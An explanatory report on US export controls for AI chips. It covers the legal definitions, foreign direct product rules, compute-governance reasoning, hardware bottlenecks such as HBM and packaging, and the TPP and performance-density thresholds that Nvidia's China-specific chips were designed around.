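# Export controls on AI hardware and data

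## What are AI export controls meant to keep from moving?

An export control is a legal rule that forbids anyone to send an item out of a country, or to pass it on abroad, without government permission. States have long applied such rules to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses, and more recently have used them to limit the spread of AI. The current US controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, restricted advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most US export controls. It has revised the rules every year since, most recently on 19 November 2026, and China has been the main target throughout.

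Governments restrict chip exports because they worry about capability transfer, which happens when one party's AI systems can do more because of inputs obtained from another party. Besides chips, capability can move abroad through datasets, trained models, rented data centres or engineers who change employers, and some of these are much easier to stop than others.

### What goes into an AI system

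*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Ben Buchanan, who wrote the paper and later worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, called the three parts the AI triad and used OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, to show how they combine. For the data, engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. The algorithm had about 175 billion adjustable numbers and learned to predict the next word. High-performance computers then ran it for days, providing the compute. Compute is the computing work available for training or running a model, and it comes mostly from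 accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI.

Skilled people are the fourth input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes them because somebody has to combine the other three, and because a good idea can substitute for a lot of hardware. For example, the researchers who developed the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors.

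Training also produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers that can be moved, and whoever holds the file can run the model. GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, would take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Another developer can also use the model's answers as training data.

### How the inputs cross a border

Accelerators cross borders as shipped goods, while data, code and weights cross as files. A company can also use compute in another country without any chip moving, by renting time on machines in a foreign data centre. People carry expertise with them when they cross a border.

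US law defines these movements more broadly than everyday speech does. The main definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a portion of the Export Administration Regulations:

- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so sending a controlled file abroad counts. So does revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export". Letting the person inspect the item can be enough, and so can a conversation.
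- A *re-export* is the movement of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another.
- A *transfer within a country* is a change in the end use or end user of an item inside one foreign country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* has it. The item itself may stay exactly where it is.

None of these acts is unlawful in itself. A control means that the exporter needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it considers each application without that presumption. The choice of policy can matter as much as the list of restricted goods. In January 2026, the BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 accelerator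 and its equivalents from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, but the rule changed their chance of getting one.

Controls also differ in what triggers the need for a licence. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts the American rules into list-based, end-user, end-use and services controls. A list-based control depends on what the item is, which for chips is defined by performance thresholds. An end-user control depends on who will receive the item, and BIS names organisations subject to such controls on its Entity List. An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item. A services control restricts help, such as engineering support, rather than goods.

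The November 2026 rule contains a new end-use control. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. (The arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.) BIS attached the licence to the chip and left the rental contract alone. The duty persists after the sale, too. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later gives a large share of them over to a Chinese company, that switch is itself a transfer, and the data centre needs a licence for it. BIS explained the purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super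 Intelligence Technology* (2026) as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

### How US law reaches goods made elsewhere

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. A rule confined to shipments from American ports would therefore miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by bringing certain foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction because of the technology behind them. For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set out three tests, and an item has to meet all of them:

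1. *Production.* The item is the direct product of listed technology or software under US jurisdiction, or it comes from a factory that is. A single "major component" of the factory is enough, which means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. It does not matter whether an American company built that equipment, so long as the equipment is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software.
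2. *Type.* The item matches one of the listed descriptions of advanced chips, or of computers and components in the same categories.
3. *Destination.* The item is going somewhere the rule covers. The version of November 2024 named groups of countries, and added companies anywhere in the world with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. The scope is now worldwide. It survives from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for licensing chips across the whole world that BIS never enforced. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept this scope when it repealed most of the scheme in November 2026.

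If an item meets the tests, US law applies to it, but whether the shipper needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses American-designed machines to make an accelerator. Although the chip has never been in the United States, shipping it from Taiwan to Shanghai is a re-export under US law, and the shipper needs a US licence. Shipping the same chip to a domestic firm in an allied country may not require one.

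BIS has written other versions of the rule for supercomputers, for Russia and Belarus, and for certain companies on the Entity List. All of them have leverage because foreign factories find it hard to do without American technology. If a factory replaced every essential machine and program with one that used no American technology, the production test would no longer cover its chips.

### Why chips rather than files

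The idea of intervening through hardware is older than the controls. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) pointed out that machine learning depends on physical hardware and that chips influence how fast the field progresses. Later that year, the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling emerging technologies, including AI. CSET replied by letter (CSET, 2019) and gave a fuller answer in February 2020.

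Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) considered software, algorithms, datasets, chips and chipmaking equipment, and recommended new controls only on the equipment. Flynn argued that controlling general AI software would be impractical, because most of it was already free online and the companies that wrote it wanted it to spread. He also argued that controls would hurt the United States by cutting American developers off from a worldwide community of contributors, deterring the foreign researchers US companies relied on, and straining relations between those companies and the government. He thought most datasets should stay uncontrolled for similar reasons. He accepted controls on narrow military or surveillance software and on militarily sensitive data, but thought the existing lists already covered them.

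By Flynn's figures, firms in the United States held 47% of the market for chipmaking equipment, firms in Japan 30% and firms in the Netherlands 17%, with most of the rest in South Korea and Germany. One company made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and are hard to copy or smuggle. It produced a few dozen a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with demand.

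Flynn opposed broad controls on chips unless controls on the equipment came first. Otherwise, he argued, a country denied chips would learn to make its own. His evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used a locally designed chip, and less than a year and a half later the machine was the fastest in the world. It held that title for two years. This is a single case, and Flynn could say only that the substitute chip *may* have been made on imported equipment, the detail that matters most to his argument for controlling equipment first. BIS instead restricted chips and equipment together in 2022.

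Flynn's brief divided AI software into general tools, which can do nothing until someone trains them, and trained systems, which each do one narrow job. Today's leading models are both trained and general, so their weights fit neither category. His advice not to restrict general software therefore does not settle whether to restrict those weights.

Sastry and colleagues turned the preference for hardware into a set of tests, based on four properties that make compute governable: detectability, excludability (whether an owner can keep others from using it), quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Quantifiability is the simplest. An official can count chips and measure their speed, but has no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. The other three properties can be expressed as four questions about any input.

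A chip can do only so much arithmetic per second, so computing power that one person is using is unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can also disconnect other users. Any number of people, however, can use the same file at once.

Data is harder to control than hardware because a file can be copied at almost no cost, whereas each new accelerator has to be made in one of the world's most complex factories. Deleting the original file also does not remove its copies, a difficulty known as the "copy problem". In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

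Power use can reveal AI chips that are installed in bulk, but not chips that are being shipped or stored. Sastry and colleagues work through the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. A few crates of servers in a warehouse draw no power, so they can't be detected this way.

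A government that wants to restrict the supply of advanced chips has only a few companies to deal with. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

| | Does one party's use shut others out? | Are copies costly? | Can anyone detect the movement? | Do few firms supply it? |
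|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | In bulk, yes; in small lots, less so | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Weights | No | No | Rarely | Yes, for the strongest models |
| Model answers | No | No | Partly | Yes, for the strongest models |

The bottom row applies Sastry and colleagues' reasoning to model answers, which they did not rate. The company that runs a model can see each request as it arrives, whereas no one can see every use of a copied file. But the company may not know who is really asking or where the answer goes next. The entries for weights and answers also assume that the developer keeps the weights private. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can supply copies. The same is true of data once it leaks, though its owner can guard it quite well until then.

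The tests measure how easily a government can control an input, but an input could pass all of them and still contribute little to what AI systems can do. The case for controlling chips therefore also depends on compute mattering a great deal, which policymakers in Washington still largely accept. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith listed talent, capital, energy, data and compute as factors in the competition with China, and judged that compute was likely to be the decisive one.

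### What the controls are for

American officials give several reasons for the controls. In the November 2026 rule, BIS cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, and says it wants to keep certain foreign companies from training advanced models on American chips. Flynn was also concerned about human rights, particularly surveillance and censorship in China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

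These aims call for different controls. If the aim is to stay ahead at the frontier, a rival country's total compute matters most, so the natural tool is a broad limit on chip exports to everyone there, including firms with no military ties. Some weapons work, however, may need very little compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models could have dangerous capabilities, and a limit on large clusters would not stop them. Controls on particular laboratories, end uses and sensitive datasets fit that problem better. For surveillance, the item to stop may be a finished program for censorship or crowd monitoring, which Flynn thought the existing controls on crime-control equipment could cover.

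The November rule looks like a compromise between these aims. It applies to Chinese companies in general, which is hard to explain if military use is the only concern. But it exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. BIS would have had little reason to exempt them if it wanted to limit all of China's AI computing. The agency also says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and each licence refusal works against that goal.

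The aims also differ in how much a delay helps. Looking back in late 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that leadership in compute gives the United States time rather than safety. A year or two of delay may satisfy someone who wants to preserve a lead, because the lead is the benefit. It probably helps much less if the aim is to keep a particular weapon from a particular army, unless there is a plan for using the time.

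## Which hardware adds most to what an AI system can do?

An AI data centre trains models, processes users' prompts and generates answers. These jobs run on much the same machines but put the most load on different parts, so a restriction can severely limit one job while barely affecting another.

### The parts of an AI data centre

The accelerator does the arithmetic. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and take half the space.

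Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same package. They hold the model's weights and, for each conversation, intermediate results called the KV cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs only in its memory, so comparing the two helps show how much memory matters. Capacity rose from 80 to 141 gigabytes, and bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read the memory, rose from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes a second. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200 generates text significantly faster at a similar hourly price.

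Interconnect carries data between chips. A server usually holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors and network cards. Inside the server, each Nvidia H100 has links that carry 900 gigabytes a second, while the network between servers is many times slower. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 uses fast links to connect 72 chips in one rack. That rack also needs liquid cooling and 120 to 140 kilowatts of power, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026).

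In training, a model processes a lot of text in parallel, so a chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations. Training speed is therefore usually limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. The chips also have to combine their results at every step, so slow links between them cause delays.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that reading a prompt resembles training. The model takes in all the tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, and arithmetic is again often the limit. But it has to generate its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. If the model is spread over several chips, the chips exchange small messages very often, and the delay on each message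 matters more than the capacity of the link.

### One model on two chips

The H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale to China, has a much slower processor than the H100 but slightly faster memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 70 gigabytes of weights.

To generate one token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights must read all of them from memory. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 57.

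To read a prompt, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 operations, or 1.4 quadrillion. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's sheet lists double that, but that speed holds only when the chip can skip half of the numbers. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 296 trillion for the H20. The H100 therefore needs at least 0.7 seconds to read the prompt, and the H20 needs at least 4.7.

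Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because it also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter. The first row below assumes training on 15 trillion tokens of text, with 10,000 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Job | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 18 days | 123 days |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Generating an answer for one user | 48 tokens a second | 57 tokens a second |

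Processing that prompt and generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 21.6 seconds on the H100 and 22.2 seconds on the H20. If the answer is longer than roughly 1,200 tokens, the weaker H20 finishes first.

This comparison makes the H20 look better than it would in typical use, because companies rarely serve one user at a time. A chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, which reduces the memory reads per user but not the arithmetic. On the same assumptions, and leaving aside the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Zhang and colleagues, who run Ant Group's AI services on H20s, observed this limit when they had the system guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together, which uses spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads. With one request per chip, guessing further ahead raised output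 from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests, it cut output from 675 to 554 because there was no spare arithmetic capacity left.

Real systems also fall well short of the ideal speeds. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group fitted a similar model to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic and only 30% of their peak bandwidth. (The bandwidth figure includes time lost in communication between chips.)

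Even so, good memory remains an advantage in practice. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports a test of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a single server of eight H20s, using the 141-gigabyte version of the chip. The server generated 271 tokens a second for one user. The best rate reported for Nvidia's B300 was 383.7, only 1.42 times as fast, although the B300 has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed at the precisions used and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. The engineers had tuned their own system heavily and took the B300 figure from elsewhere, so the true gap may be wider, though still far less than 45-fold.

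The best hardware limit depends on which use of AI a government wants to restrict. A limit on arithmetic speed slows training and makes it expensive to serve large numbers of users. It does little to stop a small number of users from getting long answers, and a limit on memory bandwidth works better for that. The Bureau of Industry and Security set ceilings on both in its January 2026 rule on the H200.

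### How compute turns into capability

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which for years was the main way hardware improved capability. Two other uses of compute have also become important since 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. In reasoning at run time, the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

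Progress sped up at about the time developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing suggests that the methods may have helped, but larger data centres arrived in the same period, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

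*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the connection more directly by fitting benchmark scores to the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning. Scores rose with compute, but the results fit two curves well, one on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points and one on which the gains eventually level off. The experiments therefore support the view that more compute improves capability here, but they don't show how long the gains will continue. Each training step also took more GPU-hours as the model's attempts became longer. Those attempts are generated text, so a good part of reinforcement learning depends on memory in the same way as answering a user does. A chip like the H20 is therefore probably more useful for training than the 123 days in the table suggest.

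AI laboratories also use compute for research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or running its public models. A laboratory with fewer chips can try fewer ideas, and this loss is hard to see from outside.

Hardware also determines how many agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can run at once. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with a trillion-parameter open model if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to the way coding agents work, the estimate fell to 500 million. That would support about 14 million agents at once, at 35 tokens a second each. Each rack can serve far fewer long tasks because they fill its memory with KV cache, the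 stored context. SemiAnalysis finds that agents also strain the links between servers, because the stored context has to move with each conversation. A large team of agents can search more possibilities and check more work in a given time, although its individual members are no more capable.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a regulator who counted only operations per second would have missed much of the increase in agent capacity.

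### A few strong chips or many weak ones

A country that can't buy the best accelerators can try to compensate by using more of the weaker ones. Epoch AI's database of chip sales contains estimates of each chip's price, power use and computing power relative to an H100. Dividing a chip's price by its relative computing power gives the cost of matching one H100.

| Chip | Number needed | Power, chips only | Price |
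|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 700 watts | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.3 | 900 watts | $26,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2.8 | 1,100 watts | $42,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 6.7 | 2,700 watts | $80,000 |

Matching the processing power of one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s, which cost more than the H100 but together have eight times its memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth is useful for generating text but mostly doesn't help with training a model.

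Making up for a smaller handicap with more chips costs much less. Nvidia proposed to sell China the B30A, a chip about half as powerful as its B300. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a cluster of B300s with the same total arithmetic and bandwidth. That would hardly deter a government that treats AI as a strategic priority. A chip has to be weakened a great deal before using more of them stops being a practical way to compensate.

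The table leaves out networking. More chips need more links, and a larger share of the traffic has to leave the fast connections inside each server. When Zhang and colleagues spread a model over 32 H20s instead of 16, the share of one kind of traffic that stayed on the fast links fell from about half to a quarter. With 32 requests per chip, output per chip dropped from 675 to 585 tokens a second. (With few requests the wider arrangement was slightly better, since each chip had fewer weights to read.)

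Using more chips also makes training less reliable, because a fault in one chip can halt the whole run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on up to 16,384 H100s in which unexpected failures caused 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If H20s failed at the same rate per chip, a cluster with the same total computing speed would need about 110,000 of them and would stop every 28 minutes. Engineers can save progress more often and restart faster, so these failures would slow training but not prevent it.

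Huawei has built its business around accepting these drawbacks. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with a dense optical network, so that they behave much like one very large server. By Epoch AI's conversion, the system equals about 296 H100s in arithmetic, compared with about 180 for one of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, but it uses more than five times as many chips. In an April 2025 analysis, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the CloudMatrix's power draw at about 559 kilowatts, which works out to two to three times as much electricity per unit of arithmetic as Nvidia's rack. SemiAnalysis argued that China could accept the higher power use because it had plenty of electricity and few advanced chips. In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger successor, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips.

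The CloudMatrix is good evidence that networking can make up for weak chips. It is weaker evidence that using more chips can overcome export controls, because a design with five times as many chips also needs a factory that can make them and enough HBM for them.

### What military AI needs

A drone that recognises targets runs on a battery and often has its radio jammed, so it needs a small, efficient chip and a small model on board. Ma and Patterson point out that HBM isn't feasible in mobile devices, and that such devices run models with far fewer weights for a single user. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family. These modules draw at most about 60 watts, and Nvidia sells them for robots and industrial cameras. Limits on data-centre accelerators don't cover such hardware, and its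 civilian market is so broad that a strict control would be hard to enforce.

Large clusters matter for training frontier models, which an army might use for planning, intelligence analysis or writing code. Running such a model takes much less hardware. The DeepSeek model that LMSYS tested has published weights, and it fitted on one eight-chip server. A headquarters with a few of these servers could use it without a large data centre.

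Cyber operations fall between the two. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. An intelligence service that accepts this lag can use an open-weight model instead of training its own. But an operation that sends out thousands of agents to look for flaws needs a lot of hardware to generate their text, and that hardware is likely to run short of memory before it runs short of processing power.

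Weapons simulations, such as models of explosions or airflow, generally use 64-bit numbers because small errors build up over many steps. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed, so the features that make it valuable for AI add little to this work. China built the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer after losing access to Intel's processors, and the machine did this type of computing without AI accelerators.

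Purchase records give some idea of what the Chinese military has bought. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, CSET, 2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The contracts covered autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, logistics, electronic warfare and target recognition, and many were for narrow tools. A follow-up, *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), identified 97 AI chips in public records, nearly all of them designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. Xilinx and Microsemi are known for reprogrammable chips, which are better suited to radar and other sensors than to training language models.

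The 97 chips in the records are far fewer than any AI data centre uses. The records leave out secret contracts and any computing that the Chinese military obtains from civilian companies, and they date from before ChatGPT. They are therefore better evidence of where the chips came from than of how much computing the military needs now. If the records were typical, a ban on large shipments would have little direct effect on the military, and controls on particular buyers would matter more.

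### Which components matter most

The ranking below gives most weight to training and running large general models, because that is what big clusters are used for. It lists the accelerator's processor, its memory, and the advanced packaging that joins them as separate items. Number 1 has the largest effect on capability or the fewest substitutes.

| Component | Effect on capability | Lack of substitutes |
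|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 | 3 |
| HBM | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 3 | 2 |
| Interconnect | 4 | 4 |
| Power supply and cooling | 5 | 5 |
| Rest of the server | 6 | 6 |

The processor ranks first because it limits both training and the reading of prompts, and determines how many users a chip can serve. But the case for putting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) first is growing as reasoning and agents take up more of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, against 13% for processors. Spending reflects scarcity as well as usefulness, so these figures alone don't settle the order.

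HBM is the hardest part to replace. By Ma and Patterson's figures, matching the bandwidth of one stack of the latest HBM would take about 32 modules of ordinary server memory and nearly ten times the power. Some designers put the memory on the processor itself, where it is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip, for example, holds half a gigabyte, so the 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 of them. This design avoids the HBM shortage but requires a larger number of advanced processors. Operators can also move part of the KV cache to ordinary memory or disks, which reduces the HBM capacity they need but not the bandwidth. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM in quantity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

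Advanced packaging ranks almost as high, because a processor can't use HBM at full speed without it. The leading chips rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS, which sets the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production, so processors weren't the bottleneck for the industry as a whole that year. A country that has lost access to TSMC, however, has to fall back on older factories. Huawei's systems show that weaker processors can still do the job, though with drawbacks.

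Interconnect has a large effect on training because it lets many accelerators work together as one system. It ranks lower because other companies can build it, as Huawei did. Power limits how much hardware a site can run, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis now rates systems by the number of agents they support per megawatt. Power also ranks lower, because generators and transformers have many other uses and come from many countries, and China makes its own. Ordinary server parts are even easier to find.

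A finished accelerator contains all three of the top components, so it is the natural item to restrict when the target can't build its own. Once the target has its own processors, withholding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters more.

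## How does the law decide which chips need a licence?

US law uses performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence, because new accelerators come out every year and a list of banned models would soon be out of date. The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that need export licences. Anyone can check a chip against them with its data sheet and simple arithmetic. Nvidia can also do this arithmetic before it designs a chip, and it sold China three products in a row that the rules in force at the time did not cover.

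### The formulas

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the manufacturer must use the one that gives the highest total processing performance (TPP), but it can ignore the extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same.

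Performance density relates that score to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only processor silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by adding silicon made with older transistors. BIS wanted this measure because a buyer could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by linking together many small, efficient chips that each fall below it.

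| Chip | 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 trillion | 20,920 | not needed | 6,000 GB/s |

The three Nvidia chips have the same area, 814 square millimetres. AMD's MI325X, which competes with the H200, needs no density figure because its TPP alone puts it on the list. The H200 scores the same as the H100 because neither formula counts memory, the only thing Nvidia improved.

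### Three chips that fell outside

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its speed multiplied by its bit length reached 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing one of them. It cut the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with the same change, so it still scored 15,832, more than three times the speed threshold. Slower links are a handicap in training a large model, but Chinese engineers could work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

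A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) dropped the interconnect test and added one for density, partly in response to complaints that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed with the complaints but simplified the calculation. Other companies asked for more notice before rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, though those buyers still had about a year to stockpile the A800 and H800.

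The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if it fits any row of this table:

| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper tier | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

For the lower tier, an exporter can notify BIS and ship without a licence if the agency clears the sale. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800. This exemption is meant mostly for gaming cards.

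The new rule required a licence for both the A800 and the H800 because of their total processing performance (TPP) alone. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met none of the rule's criteria. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the threshold of 2,400, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the threshold of 3.2.

Nvidia had to waste a lot of silicon to avoid the licence requirement with the H20. The chip is as large as an H100, with most of its processing ability switched off, and sells for about half as much. A smaller chip would have been cheaper to make, but a TPP of 2,368 on 200 square millimetres gives a density of 11.8, well into the upper tier. At that TPP, a chip must be larger than 740 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2. The density test therefore made avoidance expensive and forced an 85% cut in arithmetic speed.

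The rule did not restrict memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s.

Any fixed threshold has this problem to some degree, because manufacturers can see what to cut and will keep whatever the formula leaves out. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In 2020 only the best data-centre chip in the world scored 4,800, but by 2023 Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300 and needed a licence too. BIS could change the thresholds more often, but companies plan chips years ahead and would find it hard to know what they could sell.

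### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, without issuing a public rule, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. The letter covered what the published formulas had missed, but it also relied on a numerical threshold. Reuters reported that August that the threshold for memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes a second, and that Nvidia was preparing a card for China with 1,398.

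The same month, President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for export licences. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement had little effect, because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

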